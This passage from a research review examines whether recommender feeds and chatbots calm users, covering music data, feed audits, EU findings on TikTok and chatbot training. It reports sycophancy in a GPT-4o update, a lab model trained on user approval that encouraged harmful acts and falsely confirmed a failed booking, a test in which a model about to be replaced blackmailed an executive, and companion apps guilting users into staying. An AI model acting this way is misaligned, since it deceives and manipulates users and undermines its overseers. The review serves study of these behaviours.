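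A larger problem is that neither edited group reported a mood reliably different from that of the group that saw the original images. Gebhardt and colleagues therefore call the emotional explanation "untested rather than disconfirmed". Participants rated their mood only once, after finishing with the first feed, and this may have been too crude to detect a small change.

Even a clear change in feeling would not have shown whether soothing people keeps them on a feed. Neutral valence with minimal arousal is at the bottom of Russell's circle, where he placed sleepiness, and calm is more pleasant than that. The relaxation video may also have removed the tension that a soothing feed would relieve, and people who left the first feed only moved to another one. The experiment therefore can't show when a tense person using a soothing feed would put the phone down.

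### Relaxing music at night

There are better data on when people choose low-arousal material, but they are about music. One analysis covered 765 million songs that a million Spotify listeners in 51 countries played to the end in 2016. The researchers scored each song from highly relaxing to highly energetic, then adjusted for differences in listeners' average tastes, so the results show how the same person's choices change during the day.

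Musical intensity stayed high from about eight in the morning until eight in the evening, then fell until about three in the morning. The pattern was similar every day of the week and in every region. Listeners did not turn to relaxing music in mid-afternoon, when earlier research on Twitter had found a dip in the positive feelings people express. They may have been using energetic music to get through the slump.

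The daily rhythm is small compared with the differences between people. For listeners who weren't mainly active after midnight, average intensity rose by 0.28 points between 4 a.m. and 6 p.m. The gap between teenagers and people over 50 was 0.68 points. Older people chose more relaxing songs, which fits the age difference in Gong and colleagues' film experiments.

Heggli, Stupacher and Vuust (2021), in *Diurnal fluctuations in musical preference*, found a similar rhythm in more than two billion plays on Spotify. Loudness and tempo were lowest in a night-time block that began at 11 p.m. on weekdays. But the average tempo in every part of the day was between 122.3 and 122.8 beats a minute, a range too small to hear. The researchers suspect that most music suits any hour and that the change comes from unusual songs, such as slow ambient pieces that people play mainly at night.

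People seem to have some awareness of this. Heggli and colleagues trained a model to guess the time of day that a playlist suited, and 89 volunteers who tried it on their own playlists agreed with about 70% of its night-time guesses. But when 176 other people heard sample tracks, they were less inclined to play the typical night tracks at night than at other times. The link is clearer for music with a specific purpose. *Music we move to* cites research in which the songs people used for sleeping were generally softer and slower than other music, and often had no vocals.

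This is good evidence that many people seek quieter music at night, but it does not show that Spotify pushes them toward it. The habit is far older than streaming. Heggli and colleagues note that European composers often intended nocturnes for the evening and that Hindustani musicians associate many ragas with particular hours. A recommender that offers quieter songs late at night might only reflect a preference listeners already had. Ernst and colleagues' Spotify study also shows no sign of a push, since the relation between mood and music was the same whether listeners or an algorithm chose the songs.

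There are no obvious equivalents of these music data for rain videos, filmed train journeys and other repetitive or sleep-inducing videos, so outsiders can't say what share of viewing time such videos take up or whether that share has grown. Music is an imperfect guide to video because sleepy people can close their eyes and put the phone away when they listen to music, but usually keep looking at it when they watch a video.

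### Where calm drops out of view

The studies of feeds differ in what the researchers scored and in what they asked users.

| Study | What the researchers scored | What users reported about their own state | Use measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter test, 2023 | Emotion and politics in tweets | Four emotions after each tweet | None |
| Epstein and colleagues | Values in posts | None | Likes and replies |
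| Bluesky experiment | Outrage, toxicity and politics in posts | Enjoyment of the platform | Posts, likes and shares |
| Habib and Nithyanand | Words in video transcripts | None, as the accounts were automated | None |
| Stray and colleagues | Qualities such as compassion and outrage in posts | Well-being and recent experiences | Active time |
| Gebhardt and colleagues | Valence and arousal of images | Valence and arousal once, after the first feed | Time in the first feed |

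Most of this research concerns political text. The Bluesky team recruited only people who identified as Democrats or Republicans. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) tests the idea that feeds polarize people by showing them polarizing posts. Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) describes an experiment with nearly 5,000 X users in which turning on the "For You" feed made political opinions more conservative. But political posts made up less than a quarter of what people wrote on Bluesky, even around an election. A ranking system could make the rest calmer or more exciting without affecting the main results of these studies.

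Habib and Nithyanand's YouTube audit left out wordless videos because its accounts scored transcripts and skipped any video without one in English. That rule would exclude most recordings of rain and any video of a potter working in silence. Even when there are words, researchers can misjudge how arousing a text is.

Much of the research on what spreads also relies on counting shares. Gebhardt and colleagues cite studies in which people were more likely to share high-arousal videos, pleasant or unpleasant, and in which sadness made moral messages spread less. Because sharing is an action, share counts are a poor way to find material that makes people inactive.

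Few researchers check how users feel later. The Twitter test came closest to recording an immediate reaction, and Stray and colleagues asked about well-being in surveys over several months. They also cite an experience-sampling study that linked Twitter use to lower well-being in the short term. None of these studies shows how alert people are an hour after they stop using a feed.

An average can also hide times when a feed is calmer. Suppose a ranking system adds 20 angry posts per 100 during the day but removes 10 per 100 late at night, when tired users prefer something else. If users see four fifths of their posts during the day and the rest late at night, the system adds 14 angry posts per 100 overall. An audit that reported only this average would correctly show an increase in anger, but not the decrease late at night.

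Some researchers also assume from the start that calm is the solution. In the Bluesky experiment, a feed was successful if it contained less outrage and toxicity without reducing enjoyment. A feed that sedated its users could meet that standard. Gebhardt and colleagues chose low arousal as their target because they expected it to have the weakest pull on users. That prediction was reasonable given research on sharing, but a study of soothing would need to test it. Stray and colleagues were more cautious, since they measured ten kinds of outcome and warned that a less polarizing feed might make people's experiences worse.

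### TikTok and "autopilot mode"

In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (February 6, 2026), the European Commission, which enforces EU law, objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender. Its argument, which does not rely on anger, is that a constant supply of new videos rewards users, makes them want to keep scrolling and shifts their brains into "autopilot mode". This may lead to compulsive use and weaken self-control.

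The case falls under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The Commission said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how often people open the app and how long minors use it at night. It also considered TikTok's time-management tools too easy to dismiss, a weakness shared by the reminders in Baughan and colleagues' Twitter app. It wants TikTok to introduce effective screen-time breaks, disable infinite scroll over time and adapt its recommender.

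TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and said it would challenge them by every available means (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). If the Commission confirms them, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of the worldwide annual turnover of its owner, ByteDance (Tamsut, 2026, *EU says TikTok's 'addictive design' harms children*).

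The Commission's argument concerns how the app delivers videos, so it applies equally to someone watching angry political clips and someone watching potters. For the same reason, it offers no direct evidence that the app soothes users. The Commission says it drew on TikTok's internal data, scientific research and interviews with experts, but its announcement includes no measure of how many users go into autopilot or how they feel when they do.

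After a separate finding in July about the protection of minors, the Commission turned to the videos themselves in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, published on November 6, 2026. It objects to "rabbit holes", in which people who interact with videos about sadness, isolation or body image get more and more of them. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, notes that Amnesty International had already documented feeds drawing children from mental-health videos into depressive and suicidal material.

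Sadness is unpleasant but not highly arousing, so these feeds are neither outrageous nor soothing. They suggest that a recommender can keep supplying fairly quiet material that makes people feel worse. If researchers find that a feed's arousal has fallen, they still need to check its valence before calling it calming.

Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that TikTok uses "dispersion models" to break up runs of similar videos that are individually acceptable but may cause problems when people watch many of them. TikTok's 2025 risk report does not specify how much repetition the company allows. It rates the remaining risk as medium, partly based on how many rule-breaking videos TikTok removed. Isola points out that the number of removals cannot show whether someone is still getting a fifth permitted video on the same theme. The report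 also gives little information about what users see after they first watch such a video, which outsiders would need to detect a rabbit hole of any kind, including a soothing one.

By mid-November 2026, the Commission's findings against TikTok were still preliminary. They describe what the Commission believes after an investigation, and TikTok has the right to respond before any final decision.

### Documented anger and undocumented calm

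Those who defend the focus on outrage can reply, with good reason, that it would be a mistake to divert attention from a harm researchers have measured to one they have only imagined. Researchers have found in controlled comparisons on two platforms that engagement ranking increases anger or outrage, and Epstein and colleagues have a plausible explanation of why this might happen on X. Nobody has produced comparable evidence of a drift toward soothing content.

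Other results support this reply. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports that, of 19 values, hedonism and stimulation were the most strongly expressed in X users' engagement feeds. Stimulation means excitement and novelty, which is nearly the opposite of calm. Hedonism is harder to interpret because it could include calm pleasures, such as a comfortable evening. Younger adults in Gong and colleagues' experiments liked high-arousal films, so training a system for engagement could also lead it to offer them excitement.

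The reply is convincing for feeds of political text. The Twitter test would have detected a substantial average fall in anxiety, but it found a small rise. That result is evidence against the claim that Twitter's algorithm was mainly soothing people in early 2023.

The lack of evidence that feeds have become more soothing counts much less against that claim for video apps late at night. The audits of YouTube and X did not survey viewers about how alert they were afterwards, and the YouTube analysis did not cover wordless videos, so the audits could have missed a calming effect. Still, this gap doesn't show that video feeds have become more soothing.

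## How training shapes a chatbot's calming manner

A chatbot writes its own replies, so its maker can train it to be gentler, blunter or more cheerful with everyone at once, whereas a recommender can only serve videos that somebody has made. Researchers can also repeat much of this training on models they control, which they can't do with TikTok's feed.

### From ratings to replies

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing, and post-training then turns it into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two stages of post-training. In the first, the model learns to imitate good replies written by people or other models. In the second, called reinforcement learning, it writes its own replies, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write the kind that scored well.

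Nobody can score millions of replies by hand, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict people's judgments. In the standard method, raters see two replies to the same message and pick the better one. The reward model gives each reply a score, *r*, and training adjusts the scores until they predict the raters' choices:

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

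Suppose someone writes to a chatbot, upset about an unpaid bill. Reply A says that everyone falls behind sometimes and that the bill can wait. Reply B briefly sympathizes and drafts an email asking the company for more time. If 60% of raters prefer A, the reward model learns to score it about 0.4 points higher. Training then makes the chatbot more likely to give replies like A to everyone who writes about a bill, including people who would have preferred B.

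Ratings given right after a reply favor comfort. Reply A brings relief as soon as the person reads it, while much of the relief from reply B comes days later, when the company agrees to wait. An immediate rating therefore gives A full credit and B only part of the credit it deserves. Zillmann's television viewers learn from the same quick relief, but here it also shapes the chatbot's training through the ratings.

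Ratings from users should favour comfort more than ratings from paid staff do. A user worried about a bill feels relief at a calming reply and may press thumbs-up because of it. A paid rater reading the same exchange has no worry to relieve and can only judge whether the reply sounds supportive. This is an inference, and it would be wrong if worried people found reassurance irritating and marked it down.

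### The update OpenAI withdrew

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see a problem, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version. OpenAI's first notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the update "overly flattering or agreeable". Sycophancy is researchers' term for a model's tendency to agree with or flatter people at the expense of accuracy.

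OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first notice, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), copied on its community forum, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

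An extra training signal, such as thumbs-up ratings, can change which reply scores higher. In an invented example, the main signal gives the comforting reply 5 points and the practical one 6, and users would give a thumbs-up to the comforting reply 80% of the time and the practical one 50% of the time. If *w* is the weight on thumbs-up ratings, the replies score 5 + 0.8*w* and 6 + 0.5*w*. The comforting reply scores higher once *w* exceeds about 3.3, even though nobody at the company has decided that comfort matters more than the bill.

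OpenAI released the update after its standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and trusted the users' reactions. Those reactions included thumbs-up ratings, so OpenAI was partly judging the model by the kind of approval it had trained the model to get.

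This is good evidence that rewarding approval can make a widely used chatbot more agreeable, but much weaker evidence that it can make one more calming. OpenAI reports that the update also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and a furious person will probably stay furious if the chatbot agrees with them. The updated chatbot seems to have matched people's moods, whatever they were. OpenAI also calls its explanation an early assessment, and it does not compare the same update with and without the thumbs-up data.

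### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already produced a more extreme version of this problem in the laboratory. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), they trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on approval from simulated users. In each round, other language models played the users and marked replies as good or bad, and the researchers updated the chatbot on those marks.

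Some of the simulated users wanted to do something harmful, such as use drugs or steal, and approved of replies that supported them. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to encourage them. It learned this even when only 2% of users rewarded such replies. It identified those users from hints in their background, such as signs of gullibility, and gave everyone else suitable advice.

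A test involving ticket bookings came closer to soothing than the one in which the chatbot encouraged stealing. The chatbot tried to book a ticket, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the chatbot lower when it mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through. A false confirmation spares the traveller some annoyance, at least until they try to travel. The chatbot sometimes tried to talk the user out of the trip instead.

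The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original model on standard sycophancy tests. When Williams and colleagues used another model to filter bad conversations out of the training data, the harmful behaviour sometimes became subtler instead of disappearing.

The researchers decided in advance what the simulated users would reward, so the experiment can't show how many real people would approve of such replies. They think certain minorities of users could plausibly give this feedback. The 2% result matters for soothing because a chatbot could learn to placate a few very distressed people while its average tone stayed the same.

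### Warmth and accuracy

In a second line of research, researchers change a model's tone directly, without ratings. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, took 1,617 real conversations with chatbots and rewrote the chatbots' replies to sound warmer, with more empathy, more validation and less formal language, while keeping the same content. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies, then asked the models questions with checkable answers about general knowledge, medicine and conspiracy theories.

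The final version, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. On average, warm models gave wrong answers 7.43 percentage points more often than the originals. The gap grew to 11.9 points when users mentioned feeling sad, and sad users are probably among the most likely to want comfort. Anger and happiness made no reliable difference. The gap was 11 points when users stated a false belief. In one example, when a user who feels down says that the Earth is flat, the original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

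Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold and concise. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher, which suggests that warmth caused the warm models' additional errors.

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute that warmth causes these declines. They built a larger set of 15,870 conversations and trained models on three versions: the original replies, replies that were warm throughout, and replies whose tone suited the subject, such as direct for mathematics and warm for emotional support. Training on the original replies reduced reliability about as much as training on the warm ones, or more. The researchers attribute the declines to the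 mismatch between casual conversations and test questions. Models trained on a smaller set they built to match the tests better declined much less.

Their own figures suggest that warmth still has a downside. One of their tests, MASK, checks whether a model contradicts what it believes when a user pressures it. Scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most honest.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 |
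|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| Conversations, original replies | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Conversations, warm throughout | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Conversations, tone suited to subject | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Matched set, warm throughout | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| Matched set, tone suited to subject | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.62 |

Warm replies did better than the original ones in all three models, which supports Shi and colleagues. But they did worse than replies with a suitable tone in all six comparisons, and both versions in each set answered the same messages. Being warm on every subject therefore seems to make models less honest under pressure than being warm only in emotional conversations. The test has only 125 questions, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

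Shi and colleagues used nearly ten times as many conversations as Ibrahim and colleagues and left the control replies unchanged. Ibrahim and colleagues made their control replies deliberately blunt. A blunt style may protect accuracy, which would make the warm models look worse by comparison.

A smaller result is consistent with Ibrahim and colleagues' work. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) had 13 models play characters of varying agreeableness, and in nine of the models the more agreeable characters were more sycophantic.

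In most of this research, the researchers chose the chatbot's tone themselves, so the work shows what may come with a comforting manner but leaves open whether training on approval produces one. Shi and colleagues also used reinforcement learning with a reward for empathy, which is closer to training on approval, but they still chose in advance what to reward.

### What "calm" means inside a model

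Researchers can also change a model's tone by altering its internal activity while it writes. A language model produces a long list of numbers at each layer for every word it reads, and a concept can correspond to a direction in those numbers. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for such directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic.

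They started with 171 emotion words, including "calm", "loving" and "desperate". For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that way, without using the word itself. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity on each story and averaged it by emotion. The emotion vector for calm is, in outline,

v(calm) = average activity on calm stories − average activity across all emotions

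The researchers then removed patterns that also appeared in emotionless text. The calm vector was active, for example, when a user described sitting with a cup of tea and watching the rain. The vectors also formed something like Russell's map. Their main dimension correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, and their second at 0.66 with ratings of arousal. They don't claim that the model feels anything.

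Adding a concept's vector to the model's activity as it writes strengthens that concept, and subtracting the vector weakens it. The researchers did this with the vectors for "happy", "loving" and "calm" in conversations where users made very unlikely claims. Adding any of the three made the model more sycophantic, while subtracting any of them made it less sycophantic but harsher.

One user believed their paintings predicted disasters and had become afraid to paint. The unaltered model politely explained coincidence and suggested testing the belief by sealing a dated painting with a witness. With more "loving", the model called the paintings a gift and suggested painting sunrises. With less "loving", it gave much the same explanation as the unaltered model, but more bluntly. With less "calm", it swore, told the user they were having a breakdown and demanded in capitals that they see a psychiatrist.

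The "loving" reply comforts without addressing the problem, because a person who believes it may feel better but still fear the next painting. But happiness and calm both increased sycophancy, even though they differ greatly in arousal. Both are pleasant, so a pleasant tone may matter more here than a calm one.

Developers may also want a calm model for reasons unrelated to users' moods. In one test, the model played an office assistant that was about to be replaced and had learned of an executive's affair. It used blackmail in 22% of trials. Strengthening the model's "calm" vector reduced that rate to zero, and weakening it raised the rate to 66%. These vectors correspond to the emotional tone of the model's own writing, and the study did not measure how calm readers felt afterwards.

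### Before and after post-training

Sofroniew and colleagues also compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its base version, the model before post-training. They gave both versions neutral questions and emotionally difficult messages, and measured the vectors' activity just before each reply began. Activity at that point predicts the reply's tone well.

They describe the overall change as a shift toward lower valence and arousal. The table gives average activity for some of the concepts. All the values are small relative to the scale, which runs from −1 to 1.

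| Concept | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooding | −0.014 | 0.027 | +0.040 |
| Sad | −0.002 | 0.025 | +0.026 |
| Serene | 0.019 | 0.041 | +0.022 |
| Tense | −0.017 | −0.005 | +0.012 |
| Loving | 0.028 | 0.033 | +0.006 |
| Calm | 0.007 | 0.011 | +0.004 |
| Energized | −0.003 | −0.019 | −0.016 |
| Happy | 0.011 | −0.006 | −0.018 |
| Playful | −0.002 | −0.030 | −0.028 |

In a person, Thayer would place this lower arousal closer to tense tiredness than to calm. "Calm" hardly changed, and "tense" rose three times as much, while "energized" fell and "weary" rose. The exceptions are "serene" and "peaceful", which both rose noticeably.

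The shift was also similar whatever the user wrote. The researchers measured how much each concept changed on neutral questions and on difficult ones, and the two sets of changes had a correlation of 0.90. The changes were somewhat larger on difficult messages, but post-training seems mainly to have made the model more subdued with everyone. A model that had learned to soothe people would probably change most, and in a different way, when someone was upset.

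The replies themselves are better evidence that post-training didn't teach the model to soothe users. In one test message, a user said they had stopped talking to most people, felt that only the chatbot listened, and hoped it wouldn't tell them to spend less time with it. The base model said it was honoured by the user's trust, expressed some concern, and suggested finding support elsewhere while keeping their "special connection". The post-trained model said it was concerned and that cutting off family was a warning sign it couldn't ignore. When another user called the chatbot basically perfect, the base model sounded flattered, while the post-trained model disagreed and said the praise made it a bit uncomfortable.

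A company that wanted lonely people to keep chatting would have little reason to prefer the second set of replies. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that training moved the model away from both flattery and hostility. They can't tell which part of post-training caused this shift, and they studied only one company's model.

### Answering agitation with calm

The appendix to the same study contains a result that looks more like soothing. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write conversations in which each speaker had a randomly chosen emotion. From these they found two sets of vectors, one for the current speaker's emotion and one for the other person's. They then checked which speaker emotion's vector was closest to the vector for each emotion in the other person.

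When one speaker's arousal was high, the other's tended to be low (r = −0.47), but their pleasantness was almost uncorrelated (r = 0.07). When the researchers strengthened the vector for a nervous conversation partner, the model answered a plain greeting by telling the user not to worry.

The pattern runs in both directions, so the model would also answer a listless person with more energy. This resembles Zillmann's excitatory homeostasis, except that the chatbot does the balancing that his viewers do for themselves. The response isn't always kind, since the speaker's emotions most closely associated with a nervous partner were impatience and grumpiness.

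The correlation describes the geometry of the vectors, and the researchers did not test whether the model balances arousal in real conversations. The model also wrote the dialogues, so the pattern may partly reflect how it represents a suitable response. If the tendency is real, it could come from the human conversations in the model's training data, in which people often speak softly to someone who is panicking. A chatbot could then calm people without any training on usage data, so a researcher who observed this would still have to show that such training had increased the effect.

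### What developers say they want

Developers want their chatbots to be warm as well as honest. Ibrahim and colleagues note that OpenAI trains its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", and that Anthropic wants Claude to keep a "warm relationship" with users. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how models should behave, also discourages sycophancy.

That rule was already in place when OpenAI released the GPT-4o update. OpenAI concedes that stating its goals isn't enough without strong tests. It was researching emotional reliance, but tests for it were not yet part of the release process. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when users like the model. It also acknowledged that many more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier.

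In its first notice, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. This would help in the case of the unpaid bill, because someone who faces a late fee next week may think less of the reply that told them to wait. It would help less in the case of Alice, the hypothetical user whose assistant soothed her worries about her health until she stopped trying to eat well. She would still be satisfied a year later, so a company that asked her then would record a success.

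Sofroniew and colleagues suggest aiming for the manner of a trusted adviser who disagrees honestly but kindly. They warn against simply penalizing a model for showing negative emotion, because it might learn to hide the emotion while still acting on it. A model that always sounded calm might also fail to react properly to something alarming. In one of their tests, a user mentioned weeks of sharp chest pains and was sure they were nothing. Claude replied that it needed to be direct and that the pains required proper attention, which probably made the user more tense, and appropriately so.

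## What comfort from chatbots does to users

Researchers studying how chatbots affect users have mostly asked about loneliness and well-being, and rarely about tension or energy. Their results are relevant to whether chatbots calm people, whether the relief brings people back, and whether returning to the chatbot replaces talking to others or dealing with their problems.

### How people feel after a few minutes

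*PAIR* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot of the same name designed to help people manage their feelings. A user tells it about an event and rates how they feel on nine-point scales for valence, arousal and sense of control. The chatbot estimates how the event led to the feeling, then talks the user through one of four approaches: changing the situation, shifting attention, seeing the event differently, or calming the body directly, for example with slow breathing. The user then repeats the ratings. Nineteen American adults aged 18 to 33 used the chatbot for two weeks and completed 1,093 sessions, about half of them under three minutes long.

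In sessions that began with unpleasant feelings, arousal fell by 0.547 points on average when it started high (anxious sessions) and rose by 0.780 when it started low (dejected sessions).

Arousal moved toward the middle in PAIR's users, whether it started high or low, much as Zillmann's excitatory homeostasis predicts for television viewers. This looks like regulation rather than sedation, because a sedating chatbot would have left dejected users as listless as before, or more so. Valence also rose, so the formulas for tense and energetic arousal roughly indicate which kind of arousal changed.

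| Sessions | Valence | Arousal | Tense arousal (calculated) | Energetic arousal (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious at the start | +1.875 | −0.547 | −1.71 | +0.94 |
| Dejected at the start | +1.208 | +0.780 | −0.30 | +1.41 |
| All sessions | +0.525 | +0.334 | −0.14 | +0.61 |

By this estimate, anxious users became much less tense and somewhat more energetic, because their valence rose more than three times as much as their arousal fell. Dejected users mainly gained energy. The last two columns are approximate because participants never rated tension or energy directly.

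The study had no control group, so the same pattern could have appeared without the chatbot. Suppose a woman's arousal is usually about 5 and her ratings vary by a few points from one moment to the next. After an 8, her next rating will probably be lower even if she spends the three minutes without the chatbot, and after a 2 it will probably be higher. Sorting sessions by the first rating would then show high arousal falling and low arousal rising. This is regression to the mean, which Quan and colleagues list among the study's limitations.

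Regression to the mean probably doesn't explain all of the change in valence. It should have lowered the most pleasant sessions roughly as much as it raised the most unpleasant ones, but sessions that began at 7 or above fell by only 0.108 points, while those that began at 4 or below rose by 1.344. People may really have felt better, though perhaps because time had passed or because they had put the problem into words. One participant said that writing a problem down made it feel smaller.

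PAIR was also designed to regulate users' moods. It set a target for each user's mood and slowed the pulse of its on-screen avatar when the target was lower arousal. The results therefore suggest what a chatbot might do when it is designed to regulate moods, but they don't show what a chatbot would learn if it were rewarded for how much people use it.

Sedation can also mean doing less about the cause of the distress, and the study has a little evidence on this. On some evenings, the researchers asked participants whether they had followed the chatbot's earlier suggestions. Of 44 answers, 24 described trying one with a good result, 5 described a partial attempt or mixed results, and 8 said they hadn't tried. The comfort evidently didn't stop people from acting, but some of the suggestions, such as taking a snack break, wouldn't address a cause like an unpaid bill. The researchers also didn't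 measure how alert participants were an hour later.

### Relief from loneliness

There is stronger evidence that chatbots relieve loneliness. This is different from calming people, since a lonely person can be tense, bored or calm. In the experiments in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas and Uguralp, 2024), talking to a companion model relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. Users underestimated how much it would help.

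A later review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026), reports that an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to a chatbot built for tasks, mainly because people felt heard. Over a week of use, people got the same relief each day, but it did not build up from one day to the next.

The person in that comparison was a stranger, and ongoing contact with the same person may do more. De Freitas describes another study in which people texted either a chatbot or a randomly assigned peer every day, and texting the peer reduced loneliness more. This second comparison was not quite even, because the human pairs had briefly met face to face and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations.

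The relief from television was similarly brief, but the viewers Kubey and Csikszentmihalyi studied also stayed passive and less alert afterwards. None of this research shows that chatbots have the same aftereffects.

### Coming back for more

If short-lived relief builds a habit, people who get it every day should use the chatbot more and find it hard to give up. PAIR's users rated it slightly more helpful in the second week than in the first, but they didn't use it more often. This is weak evidence either way, because the researchers scheduled some of the sessions and paid people for completing them. One participant reported that on day 15 they "actually missed talking to it."

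A better test is whether people keep using a chatbot once nobody is paying them to. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games such as Wordle. Four weeks after the trial ended, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey. Only 14 of the Replika users were still chatting with it, compared with 40 of the word-game players who were still playing.

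This is evidence against the idea that a companion app will hook anyone who tries it, but it is less informative about people who go looking for one. The participants had signed up for a paid study and might not have wanted a companion, whereas someone who downloads Replika after a bereavement has a need for it to meet. The *New York Times* word games are also a demanding comparison because millions of people already play them as a daily habit. People may keep doing a crossword because it is fun, which is different from feeling unable to stop.

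OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab examined heavier use in two 2025 studies. In the first, OpenAI used automated tools to search millions of ChatGPT conversations for emotional content and found that a small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of it. An average across all users could therefore hide a large effect on a few.

In a 28-day trial, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Those who talked for longer reported more loneliness, more emotional dependence and less time with other people. This is only a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may have had more reason to talk.

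The researchers randomly assigned people to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics, or whatever they liked. Compared with people who could choose any topic, those who discussed personal matters ended up slightly lonelier but tended to be less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. If comfort made people dependent, the personal conversations should have increased their dependence.

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) uses August 2024 data on why 114 American adults used AI: to escape their problems, for company, for entertainment or to get things done. A year later, the researchers measured problematic use, meaning use that a person finds hard to control and that interferes with the rest of life. People with stronger motives of any kind reported more problematic use.

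They then tested what might connect the motives to the later problems, including how often people used AI and whether they used it "to manage my feelings" or to overcome difficulties (emotional use). Emotional use accounted for 77% of the link for people who had wanted company and 52% for those who had wanted escape, compared with 22% and 17% for frequency. Even among people whose motives were practical, emotional use accounted for most of the link. The percentages come from separate models and are unstable in a sample this small, but emotional use accounted for more of the link than frequency did for every motive.

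This fits the idea that people come to depend on relief, but the study can't establish it. Suh and colleagues measured emotional use and problematic use in the same survey, so they don't know which came first. Part of the connection also comes from overlap between the two measures. The scale they adapted for problematic use counts turning to ChatGPT to relieve anxiety or helplessness as a sign of a problem, which is very close to using it to manage feelings.

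They also left out two of the scale's original items because another questionnaire in the survey covered similar topics. One item was about feeling anxious or irritable without access to the chatbot, and the other was about trying unsuccessfully to cut down. Those items come closest to Kubey and Csikszentmihalyi's claim that stopping feels worse than continuing. In any case, problematic use was rare, with only 7 of the 114 people scoring above the midpoint of the scale.

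### When the user says goodbye

Companion apps also keep users chatting in ways that have little to do with comfort. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) used GPT-4o to play a user who chatted briefly with a companion app and then said goodbye, and collected 200 replies from each of six apps. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used emotional tactics to keep the user from leaving, such as guilt, a hint of something the user was about to miss, or a description of the character grabbing the user's arm. The rate was highest for PolyBuzz (59%) and Talkie (57%). The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for wellness, used no such tactics.

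The researchers then tested manipulative replies on 1,161 people. Each person talked to a chatbot named Jessie for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Jessie answered with either a calm farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and the person could leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed (seconds) | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
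| Wished the user a calm and peaceful day | 15.9 | 0.23 |
| Claimed to exist only for the user and begged them to stay | 41.7 | 0.93 |
| Complained that they were leaving too soon | 43.1 | 0.98 |
| Demanded an answer | 55.1 | 1.46 |
| Grabbed the user's arm | 63.3 | 1.59 |
| Said there was one more thing to tell them | 97.8 | 3.60 |

Curiosity explained the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger explained why people sent more messages after all five replies. People did not stay because they were enjoying themselves. In a sample of people who wrote back, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite about it, including one who told a pleading chatbot to take care of itself.

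These replies work by unsettling users who were ready to leave, not by soothing them. The guilt appeals didn't seem to depend on users feeling guilty, perhaps because people don't feel responsible for a chatbot after 15 minutes. In his review, De Freitas suggests that long-term users might feel responsible, since people have an instinct to care for anyone who seems distressed. He predicts that the tactics will work better on more attached users, but this hasn't been tested.

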